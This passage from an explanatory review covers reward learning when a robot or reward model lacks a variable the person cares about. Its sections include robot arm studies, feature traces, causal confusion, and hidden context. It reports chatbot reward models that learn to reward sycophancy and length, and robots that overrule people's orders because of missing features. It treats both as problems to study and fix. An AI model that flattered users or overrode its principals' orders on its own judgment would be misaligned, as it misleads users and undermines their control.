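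The method did worse when the participants stood in a different place at the start, although the arm's start and end points were the same. Some movements that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop as well. The robot inferred from one of these movements, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest way around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low values of $\beta$. With all 12 demonstrations together, the robot only slightly favoured the explanation that people cared about the laptop, and its confidence stayed low.

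The calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so for physical corrections Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. Let $u$ be the person's push, and $u^*$ the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ says how much the person minds effort. If a push of strength 1 would have been enough and the person used 1.1, the difference in the brackets is 0.21. If she used 3, it is 8, and $\hat\beta$ is 38 times lower. A person who pushes much harder than the known features require is probably trying to change something else, such as the angle of the cup.

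In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks. In two of them, the robot lacked the feature people were correcting. In those two tasks, a robot that estimated $\beta$ ended up closer to the desired movement than one that kept $\beta$ fixed ($p = 0.001$), and participants reported less unwanted learning. There was no significant difference in the tasks where the robot had the feature. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ only avoided learning something false, and still didn't learn what the person wanted.

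### A missing feature or a careless person

The main objection to this method is that a low $\beta$ also fits a person who is careless or biased. If the person in the example had tossed a coin each time, she could easily have taken each path three times. The robot would compute the same posterior, because length is the only feature it considers. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

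The problem appeared in one of their own tests, which asked participants to keep the cup close to the table. The robot already had a feature for distance from the table. It added up that distance at every point in the movement, so the movement it scored best drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the arm gradually, which feels more natural. The robot therefore interpreted a single demonstration as noisy, even though no feature was missing. All 12 demonstrations together gave the right answer with reasonably high confidence.

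Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more data and making it more varied. This helps when a known feature stands in for a missing one, as the laptop did for the person's body. It helps less with identifying a careless person, because if someone takes each path fifty times, $\beta$ will be close to 0 whether she is avoiding laptops or choosing at random.

Calibration handles ordinary clumsiness better. Before the study of corrections, Bobu and colleagues had another 12 people correct features the experimenters had chosen, so they knew which corrections the robot's features could explain. They recorded the values of $\hat\beta$ that each type of correction produced. The robot uses these records to estimate how likely its features are to explain a new correction, and adjusts its weights accordingly. This works as long as new users are about as clumsy as the people in the calibration. Otherwise,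 the robot might mistake the effects of a user's weak arm for an unusual preference.

The robot could also check whether its prediction errors vary with something it records but doesn't use as a feature. In the example, the laptop's position predicts all six choices, which six coin flips would do only one time in 64. The farmer used the same kind of evidence when he compared sprayed and unsprayed harvests to tell bad luck from bad press.

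A variable can predict a person's choices perfectly without being part of her reward. She may take the long path because she wrongly believes that the laptop's cable blocks the short one. A robot that added the laptop to her reward would predict her behaviour well but misunderstand what she wants. It would keep avoiding laptops for her even after she learned that the path was clear.

In the short run, the robot may not need to know why $\beta$ is low. At $\beta = 0$, all weights make the person's behaviour equally probable, so the robot's belief about the weights doesn't change. That is reasonable whether she is careless or has a preference the robot can't represent. But the cause matters for what the robot does next, since asking a careless person to explain a new feature wastes her time, and ignoring a serious objection could lead the robot to spill coffee on the laptop.

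### Orders the robot can't explain

A missing feature does more harm if the robot may overrule the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot treats the orders as noisy choices, estimates the weights from them, and takes the action that its estimate favours. Its *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it gets on average than a robot that always obeys.

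If it has the right features and a correct model of the person's mistakes, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better unless the person's orders are always optimal, because it can ignore her mistakes.

This changes when the robot is missing features. Suppose a robot manages the barley farm and knows only about yield. It has learned from earlier orders that the farmer wants good yields. She now tells it not to spray because she is worried about newspaper coverage. The robot calculates that spraying is worth 9 and not spraying is worth 6, so it treats her order as a mistake and sprays. She gets 3 on average instead of 6, so the robot's autonomy advantage is −3.

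Milli and colleagues simulated the general case with ten actions per step and ten features that mattered to the person. Robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with surplus features obeyed more often than a robot with exactly the right features, but still eventually gained as much as possible from their autonomy. Surplus features give a robot more ways to explain an order. If the farmer mistakenly orders spraying at full moon, a robot with a feature for the phase of the moon may infer that she likes to spray then, and obey.

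They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. That is good advice if the aim is obedience, but it weakens the warning from a low $\beta$, because a robot with many features can explain almost anything a person does. Designers also can't include a feature they haven't thought of. The simulated features were independent, so a known feature could not stand in for a missing one as the laptop did in the arm experiments.

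Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. A robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from a single order will follow that order whenever some set of weights makes it the best action. Their robot always obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led to the same action. If the actions differ too often, the robot decides that its features are wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

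The test can detect more when there are more options. With paths of 1 m and 2 m, either choice is best for some weight on length, so the test would never detect the missing laptop feature. With paths of 1, 2 and 3 m, no positive or negative weight makes the middle one best, so a person who chose it would give the robot reason to suspect a missing feature. With ten paths of different lengths and a person who doesn't care about length, only about two choices in ten would pass the test.

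The test has an advantage over a low $\beta$ because the maximum-likelihood robot doesn't need to know how reliable the person is. A wrong value of $\beta$ rescales the robot's estimated weights without changing which action scores highest. (The paper's own $\beta$ runs the other way, with 0 for a perfectly rational person.) But the test assumes that people choose in the noisy way the model describes, so it doesn't answer the objection about bias.

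### Teaching the feature with traces

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that a robot that suspects a feature is missing should ask about the feature itself rather than ask for more demonstrations of the task. A demonstration mixes what matters to the person with how she trades those things off. It also contains few examples of bad states, because she is trying to avoid them.

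A person can teach the robot a missing feature by giving *feature traces*. To teach it about closeness to a laptop, she places its hand directly above the laptop and then moves the hand away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from different heights. The feature should only decrease along each trace. She doesn't have to assign the feature a number, which people do unreliably.

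The robot then trains a neural network $\phi$ to reproduce this ordering. For any two states $s$ and $s'$, the network gives a probability that the feature is higher in $s$:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

This is the noisy-choice model again, with feature values in place of rewards. Training makes this probability high for every pair in which $s$ comes earlier in a trace than $s'$. It also pushes different traces towards the same feature value at their starting points, and likewise at their end points, because otherwise each trace could have its own scale. Ten traces with 40 states each yield 7,800 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of matching ends, so a few minutes of teaching can produce a fair amount of data.

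The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the correction it couldn't explain and uses it to adjust the weight. It can reuse that correction because its raw input already included the positions of its joints and of the objects around it. It lacked a function of those positions that mattered to the person. If the laptop's position had not been in the input, no number of traces from the person could have taught the robot how far away the laptop was. The farmer in the models of Innes and colleagues can't reuse her old seasons, because she never recorded whether there was bad press.

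Bobu and colleagues tested the method on six features. An expert recorded 20 traces for each, or 40 for the two hardest. The researchers then compared the learned features with the true ones in 10,000 states, many of them far from any trace. The errors were much smaller than an untrained network's and generally shrank with more traces. The network needed only about four traces to learn distance from the table or from the laptop. It learned the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalizes passing between two objects, but not the detail. It also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, because some of them happened to vary together in the data, so the researchers trained it on one or the other.

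In three tasks with one feature missing, the robot learned a reward either from traces and a correction or from full demonstrations, with a network that could use the raw input as well as the known features. The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more states. They also led to better movements on 100 new pairs of start and end points.

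Twelve people new to the method taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out meeting in person. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. But they all had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which feature to teach. A user who pushes the arm away in irritation may not know exactly what she objects to. If it is something like comfort, she may not know where a trace should begin.

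In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of this work, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) start the robot with no features. A person teaches it features one at a time, then gives demonstrations to show how they combine. This usually beat learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in the simulator.

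More recent work gives each feature its own $\beta$. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models a person who, when comparing two movements, may attend closely to the laptop and not at all to the table. A single $\beta$ would treat this common form of carelessness as if it affected everything she does. The model has a different purpose, though, which is to handle features that the robot already has but the person's teaching neglected. The robot needs a list of candidate features to begin with, which designers can write by hand or a language model can suggest from a description of the task.

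### Learning without predefined features

A robot can also learn a reward directly from its raw input, without a list of features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train neural networks to score what the person showed higher than slightly altered versions of it. A factory worker can guide the arm through attaching a chair leg, correct the angle on the next attempt, and later rank several attempts, and all of this trains the same reward. Nobody has to list the angle of the chair leg as a feature beforehand. In simulations and a user study, the robot learned tasks more accurately than existing methods did, particularly tasks that nobody had anticipated.

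This is compatible with the results for feature traces, where learning from raw input did worse, because the two comparisons used different baselines. A flexible network can do better than a feature list that lacks the important feature, and still do worse than a list to which someone has just added it.

A more flexible learner needs more data. Suppose a robot watches the six walks across the room and records a hundred irrelevant, random yes-or-no facts about each. Each fact has a one-in-32 chance of matching the six choices perfectly, in one direction or the other, so on average about three will explain the choices as well as the laptop does. To rule them out, the robot needs more walks that separate the effect of the laptop from those facts. With too few, it may learn a reward that fits the demonstrations and fails elsewhere. Bobu and colleagues saw signs of this in their comparison network,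 whose rewards depended heavily on which demonstrations it received and didn't improve steadily with more of them. They think a much larger number of demonstrations, which people would have had to provide, might have fixed this.

Flexibility also makes a missing variable harder to notice. If the laptop isn't in the robot's input but the time of day is, a flexible network may learn that the person likes long paths at 9:05, 9:40 and 11:15. This fits every choice so far, so $\beta$ stays high and the robot has no sign that a variable is missing. If path length were the robot's only feature, $\beta$ would have fallen after the same six walks.

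## Choosing among candidate variables

Even if a robot records the laptop, the time of day and a hundred other facts about each walk, it still has to decide which of them the person's reward depends on.

### Language models as a source of candidates

Candidate variables can come from a designer, an expert or, in much recent work, a language model. The farmer could describe her farm to one and ask what people in her position tend to care about. Bad press would probably be on the list, even if she had never thought of it.

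Unlike the expert in Innes and Lascarides's models, a language model lacks knowledge of what the farmer's own reward depends on, so its suggestions may include things she doesn't care about and omit an unusual concern of hers, such as skylarks. She should test the suggestions before she adds them.

### Well taught, underspecified or irrelevant

Suppose a person teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee by guiding its arm. She keeps the cup upright every time, so the cup's angle is *well taught*. The cup's distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. If she cares about this distance but had too much else to think about, it is an *underspecified feature*. The cup's distance from an apple on the table varies just as much, but she doesn't care about the apple, so that feature is *irrelevant*.

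The demonstrations can't tell the robot whether the laptop is like the apple. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why with the noisy-choice model that has a separate $\beta$ for each feature:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

Only the product $\beta_i w_i$ affects what the person does. It is zero if she doesn't care about the laptop ($w_i = 0$) or if she cares a great deal but ignores it ($\beta_i = 0$). More demonstrations of the same kind would leave the robot equally unsure which is true.

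### Using variation to find neglected features

The robot can at least use variation across demonstrations to find the features that the person didn't control. Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 10, 35, 20, 50 and 25 cm in five demonstrations, while its tilt stays between 1 and 3 degrees. The variance is about 230 square centimetres for distance and 0.5 square degrees for tilt. The robot can't compare these units directly, so it needs to know how much each feature varies when people control it and when they don't.

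Merker and colleagues get these reference values from simulation. They generate demonstrations from artificial teachers who attend to every possible subset of the features, and record the variances that result. For a set $U$ of features that the person may have neglected, the robot then calculates

$$P(U \mid \text{variances}) \propto P(U) \prod_{i \in U} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{neglected}) \prod_{i \notin U} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{attended to})$$

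and picks the most probable set. If a variance of 230 is four times as likely from teachers who neglect the laptop, and the robot started with even odds, it gives a probability of 0.8 to neglect.

The number of sets doubles with each feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight, and irrelevant features vary widely too. The researchers therefore first have a language model, GPT-5.2, judge whether each feature is relevant. The prompt tells it to accept a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to reject it when in doubt. This avoids asking people about apples, but it could also remove a feature that one person cares about and most people don't. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could guard against this by naming the features it is uncertain about and asking whether they matter before it collects more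 demonstrations.

A feature can vary little even when the teacher is paying no attention to it. If the laptop stays in a far corner throughout the lesson, the cup's distance from it may hardly change, and the test could class that distance as well taught although nobody has taught the robot anything about it. The formula also treats the variances as independent, which is wrong when moving the cup away from the laptop brings it closer to a person.

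Once the robot has chosen a feature, it says that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. They gave extra demonstrations after this explanation, after watching the robot perform the task, or with no guidance. The learned reward improved by 0.021 after explanations, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test movements. It got worse by 0.016 after people watched the robot and by 0.018 without guidance.

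The improvement depended on how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. Because it had told people which feature to focus on, it could assume a high $\beta$ for that feature and a low $\beta$ for the others. Without this assumption, the demonstrations that followed explanations also made the learned reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumption in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether a robot can infer what real people neglected from the variation in their demonstrations.

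### Asking people to compare two movements

Asking for more demonstrations means more work for someone who has already struggled to give good ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues instead have the robot show the person two movements and ask which she prefers. Before asking, the robot adjusts its belief about the weights based on how it has sorted the features.

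The belief is a bell curve for each weight, with a mean and a *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. For well-taught features, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. For underspecified ones, it sets the precision to zero, which makes the belief flat. For irrelevant ones, it sets the mean to zero and the precision to

$$\lambda = c\,\tilde\tau,$$

where $\tilde\tau$ is the median precision of the well-taught features and $c$ is the share of ten answers in which the language model called the feature irrelevant. In an invented example with nine such answers out of ten for the apple, the belief changes as follows:

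| Distance from | Robot's diagnosis | Weight after the demonstrations | Weight before the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Well taught | 0.6, precision 100 | 0.6, precision 100 |
| Person | Underspecified | 0.3, precision 100 | Flat |
| Apple | Irrelevant | 0.2, precision 100 | 0, precision 90 |

Without this edit, the robot would be confident in the weight that the demonstrations had accidentally given to distance from the person, and it would use its first questions to correct that weight.

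The robot then picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most, as measured by *information gain*:

$$I = H(w) - \sum_{q} P(q)\, H(w \mid q).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $q$ is a possible answer. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to want the cup far from people or near them, which is one bit of uncertainty. It shows her one movement that stays far from people and one that comes close. If she would choose the far movement with probability 0.9 when she wants the cup far away and 0.1 when she wants it near, her answer reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits on average, a gain of 0.53. If both movements keep the same distance from people, she is equally likely to choose either one whichever preference she has, so the robot learns nothing about it. Because the edited belief is uncertain mainly about underspecified features, the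 robot asks mainly about those.

It can also tell her to focus on the underspecified feature. It then sets $\beta$ to zero for all other features when it interprets her answer.

### Simulations and a study with people

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The simulated teacher gave ten initial demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, which makes ten configurations per scene. On average, the robot with the edited belief obtained 13.0 per cent more reward than one using standard preference learning after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at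 that person.

A version that edited only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full version. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about neglected features.

When the simulated person had neglected only one feature, telling her where to look raised the robot's reward at first, but the reward declined as the robot asked more questions. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to no more than 1. If the answers raise the weight for distance from the person to 0.9, the weight for the laptop can't be more than about 0.44, even if the demonstrations correctly put it at 0.6. The robot also can't learn how she trades one feature off against the others from answers about that feature alone.

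In a study with 12 people, the edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, by about the same amount. Using both helped more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Participants' rankings of the methods didn't differ significantly. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest.

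The experimenters supplied the true sorting of the features in every condition, and a program produced the initial demonstrations. The study is good evidence that a correct diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't show that a robot can make one from a real person's demonstrations.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If the robot wrongly classes a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate and starts again from zero. In some of the simulations, a robot that made this mistake began with a lower reward than one given the correct classification, and needed answers to its questions to make up the difference.

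The opposite mistakes look harder to repair. If the robot mistakes a neglected feature for a well-taught one, it keeps a wrong weight with high confidence. If it then tells the person to concentrate on something else, it sets $\beta$ for the neglected feature to zero, so none of her answers can correct that weight directly. Calling a relevant feature irrelevant similarly leaves its weight stuck near zero. In the example above, a precision of 90 gives a standard deviation of about 0.105, so a true weight of 0.6 would be nearly six standard deviations from the mean. The method doesn't revise its sorting as answers come in, although Merker and colleagues propose this as an extension.

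### Learning from the wrong variables

A learned reward can also depend on variables that have nothing to do with what the person wants. In an early systematic study of this problem, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between simulated movements. They then checked the networks on new comparisons, and trained robots to maximize either the learned reward or the true one:

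| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and spinning let it reach speeds far outside that data. The new comparisons didn't expose the error because they involved the same sort of movements as the training data. Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, meaning that the learned reward tracks something that accompanies success in the data but doesn't contribute to it.

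Removing irrelevant features helped the reaching robot a great deal, but not the feeding robot. Most of the training movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth. This distance is negative behind the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. The reward depended on the right variable but in the wrong way, so changing which variables it included would not fix the problem.

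In another comparison, hiding the food from the network that learned the reward reduced the feeding robot's success rate from 97 per cent to 4 per cent. Without that variable, the network gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth and to some irrelevant joint movements, so the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food. A robot may therefore need to observe a variable to learn the reward even if it can do the task without it.

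### Using language to narrow the scope

A few words from a person can often identify which variable they care about when many comparisons can't. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives the example of someone who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. Her choices don't show whether she likes large boxes or red ones, but a short written reason does. Adding such reasons to the comparisons significantly reduced causal confusion.

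*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to choose variables when learning a reward from demonstrations. The language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, random noise is added to each of the other numbers, and the reward network is penalized if its output changes. The network can still use a number marked irrelevant if the demonstrations support it strongly enough. A stricter version sets those numbers to zero, so the network can't use a relevant number that the language model marked irrelevant by mistake.

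This matters because the masks were imperfect. With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant number, but 21 per cent of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away", 47 per cent of the marked numbers were irrelevant, and the model missed 9 per cent of the relevant ones. When a language model first used the demonstration to work out what the person meant, the irrelevant share fell to about 30 per cent, but about 12 per cent of the relevant numbers were missed. The strict version did poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The lenient version stayed reliable, and a method that used the instructions without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it.

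### Length and flattery in chatbot rewards

Chatbot developers often train a *reward model*, a network that scores replies, on people's comparisons of pairs of replies. They then train the chatbot to get high scores. If people tend to prefer the longer reply, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. It may also learn to reward *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users or flattering them regardless of the truth.

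Since nobody can list every such irrelevant variable, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the relevant ones, such as factual accuracy. The language model rewrites replies to be better or worse in one of these respects, which trains the reward model to respond to that difference. The method also pairs two replies with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither reply answers the question, so the reward model learns to ignore their other differences. The method improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by up to 5.4 per cent. But if the language model omits a relevant quality, the reward model has to learn it from the original comparisons, where it may be correlated with length.

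*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates the network's internal representation of a reply into relevant and irrelevant factors and bases the score on the relevant ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) chooses, for each new dataset, which of several predefined attributes a finished reward model should depend on less, and edits the model accordingly.

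Removing one irrelevant variable can increase the influence of another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a correction for length is most likely to shift training pressure onto sycophancy and a confident tone. The paper also cites experiments in which two corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer reply. Length sometimes indicates useful content, so treating it as irrelevant for every prompt is also a mistake.

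Sycophancy has been hard to eliminate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model scored the correct answer highest when the user didn't suggest an answer. Adding a suggestion led to significant sycophancy in all five, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

A designer can also limit the scope directly. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward depends on a *rubric*, a list of named behaviours. A reward model trained this way on one set of preferences rewarded sycophancy, even though the written principles behind those preferences discouraged it. Because sycophancy was on the list, the researchers could find its coefficient and change it. Limiting the reward to the rubric makes it harder for the reward model to learn biases that depend on other information, but also harder to learn anything valuable that the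 rubric leaves out.

### Variables that differ between people

Sometimes the missing variable is a fact about the person giving the feedback. Suppose a farmers' cooperative trains one program to advise all its members, using their choices between pairs of farming plans. Not spraying is worth 6 to every farm. Spraying is worth 9 to the four in five farms that are remote, but −21 to the rest, which are next to a village, where spraying leads to ruinous publicity. On average, spraying is worth $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times (-21) = 3$, so if every farm has to follow the same plan, not spraying is better.

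The program doesn't know where any farm is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a variable *hidden context*, because it affects people's answers but is not in the learner's input. They prove that with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks the options by a voting rule called the *Borda count*:

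$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$. Spraying gets $(0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65$ and not spraying gets $(0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35$, so the program recommends spraying. If the farmers rated honestly, a program that learned from numerical ratings by ordinary regression would estimate 3 for spraying and 6 for not spraying, and would recommend not spraying.

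The Borda count always agrees with the majority when there are only two options, but with more, the result depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the list also includes four equally poor plans that everyone ranks below not spraying, but that the village farmers still prefer to spraying. Spraying now scores $(0.5 + 5 \times 0.8)/6 = 0.75$ and not spraying scores $(0.5 + 0.2 + 4)/6 \approx 0.78$, so the program changes its recommendation although no farmer has changed her mind. The remote farmers now have a reason to lie, because they could reverse the recommendation again by pretending to rank not spraying last.

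A different learning algorithm wouldn't solve this in general. If spraying were worth 5 to the village farmers instead of −21, they would still prefer not to spray and would make the same choices, but spraying would be worth 8.2 on average and would be the better plan. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Standard preference learning does recover it if the hidden context affects all options in the same random way. They also point out that giving full weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous, so the average isn't always the better guide.

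Their method, *distributional preference learning*, can help detect hidden context. It estimates a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number, and calculates $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that the observed variables explain. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had compared chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined without labels. Like a low $\beta$, a low $r^2$ can also come from one person's inconsistent answers.

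The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply to a safe one for 25 per cent of the prompts. Another version of their method, which scored each reply by the low end of its range, did so for 13 per cent and was only slightly less accurate on helpfulness.

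The cooperative's program would do better still if it asked each farmer where her farm was. It could then advise the remote farms to spray and the others not to, for an average of $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 6 = 8.4$, compared with 6 for the best single plan.

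## Revising the model once the variable is known

Once the farmer learns from the expert that she cares about bad press, she can record it every year. But everything she knows about farming comes from seasons when she didn't record it, so she has to decide what to do with the data from those seasons.

### A record with a blank column

In the models of Innes and Lascarides, an agent learns the direct causes, or *parents*, of each variable by comparing possible sets of them. For each set, it counts how often the variable took each value under each combination of the parents' values. When the agent discovers a variable $Z$, none of its records of past states include the value of $Z$. It therefore has no counts involving $Z$ and can't compare a set of parents that contains $Z$ with the sets it already knew.

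A new action is much easier to add than a new variable. The one-shot model assumes that nobody can perform an action without being aware of it, so a farmer who learns about fungicide can record that she didn't use it in any past season and keep all her counts. In the sequential model, each action has its own causal model, so the agent adds one for the new action and leaves the others unchanged.

The simplest way to deal with a new variable is to start learning again from nothing, but this discards what the agent already knows. After being told about newspapers, the farmer would have to relearn how insects affect her yield.

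The agent could instead estimate the missing values. A standard method, *expectation maximization*, fills them in using the current model, re-estimates the model from the completed record, and repeats until the results settle. Innes and Lascarides reject it because it is slow. Each round processes the whole history. The agent also can no longer score each variable's parents separately, which makes searching for the best causal structure impractical with more than a handful of variables.

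This objection has little force on the small farm. The reward is deterministic, and the four combinations of yield and press have four different rewards (10, 0, −5 and −15). Once the farmer knows her reward function, she can therefore work out from her old accounts which years had bad press, and so how often spraying led to it. Innes and Lascarides's agent doesn't use past rewards in this way when it learns causes.

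The farmer could also use each season only for the models it can test. Suppose she has 100 seasons on record and recorded the new variable only in the last ten. She could score the old sets of causes on all 100 seasons and the sets with the new variable on those ten. However, the usual scores multiply a probability for every season, so a longer record lowers the score. A model that gives each season's outcome a probability of 0.7 scores $0.7^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{-16}$ on the full record. A model that does no better than a coin toss gets a much higher score, $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$, because it is scored on only ten seasons.

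Innes and Lascarides avoid this by dropping the data from the old seasons for every model and using what the agent had concluded from those seasons as its starting belief. The agent then compares all the models on the same new data and can still score each variable's parents separately.

### Old conclusions as starting beliefs

Let $S$ be a possible set of parents for some variable the agent already knew, and let $P(S \mid D)$ be the probability it gave to $S$ on its old data $D$. When the agent discovers $Z$, the sequential version sets

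$$P'(S) = \begin{cases} (1-\rho)\,P(S \mid D) & \text{if } Z \notin S,\\ \rho\,P(S \setminus \{Z\} \mid D) & \text{if } Z \in S. \end{cases}$$

The number $\rho$ is the prior probability that one variable is a parent of another, and it was 0.1 in the experiments. So each old parent set keeps nine tenths of its probability, and the other tenth goes to the same set with $Z$ added.

For example, suppose the farmer wants to know what affects her yield. She has considered only the number of insects in spring ($Y$), and has come to give a probability of 0.7 to insects as a parent and 0.3 to no parents. She then learns about infestation of the crop ($Z$):

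| Parents of GoodYield | Before the discovery | After the discovery | If she starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Insects | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Infestation | – | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Insects and infestation | – | 0.07 | 0.01 |

A farmer who starts again loses all her evidence about insects, since the original prior strongly favours having no parents.

The one-shot version takes 99 per cent of the new belief from this rule and 1 per cent from the original prior, which changes the four probabilities to about 0.275, 0.625, 0.031 and 0.069. To save time, the agent has by then discarded parent sets that looked very unlikely. The rule alone would give these sets a probability of zero, but the 1 per cent from the prior gives them a small chance again.

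The agent has no evidence yet about the causes of $Z$, so it uses the original prior for them. In the one-shot version, a farmer who has just heard of bad press therefore assigns a probability of only about one in ten to spraying being a direct cause of it. Odd rewards after spraying may well be why she asked and found out about bad press, but the rule does not take this into account.

### How much the past should weigh

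The agent also needs probabilities for a variable's values given its parents. It estimates the probability of value $i$ when the parents have values $j$ as

$$\frac{N_{i,j} + \alpha_{i,j}}{\sum_{i'} \left(N_{i',j} + \alpha_{i',j}\right)}.$$

Here $N_{i,j}$ is the number of recorded cases and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is a *pseudo-count*, an imaginary number of earlier cases that expresses what the agent believed before it had data. On discovering a variable, the agent sets every $N$ to zero. In the one-shot version, it then sets

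$$\alpha_{i,j} = K \times P(i,j),$$

where $P(i,j)$ is the probability that its old model gave to the combination. The constant $K$ fixes how many new cases the old conclusions are worth. Innes and Lascarides used $K = 5$.

Suppose half of the farmer's 100 seasons had few insects, and 45 of those 50 brought a good yield. The old probabilities are 0.45 for few insects with a good yield and 0.05 for few insects with a poor one, so with $K = 5$ the pseudo-counts are 2.25 and 0.25. Her estimated chance of a good yield when there are few insects is still $2.25/2.5 = 0.9$. But if the next season has few insects and a poor yield, the estimate falls to $2.25/3.5 = 0.64$. With her original counts it would have fallen only to $45/51 = 0.88$. The agent therefore keeps its estimates but loses nearly all of its confidence in them. A larger $K$ would preserve more of that confidence, but the agent might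 then hold on to estimates that were wrong because a variable was missing.

If infestation is among the parents, the agent splits the pseudo-counts equally between seasons with and without infestation. Both cases start with an estimate of 0.9, so the farmer assumes that infestation makes no difference until she sees otherwise. The 2018 model of Innes and colleagues, with $K = 20$, instead set the pseudo-count to 10 for every combination that involved the new variable. The farmer would then have started with an estimate of 0.5 whenever she took infestation into account, whatever she had learned about insects.

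### Rebuilding the reward and keeping the values

In the sequential version, the farmer's reward tree has only one test before the discovery. It tests whether the yield is good and leads to a reward of 10 or 0. When bad press enters the scope, the agent revisits its tests and checks whether testing for bad press would separate the rewards better.

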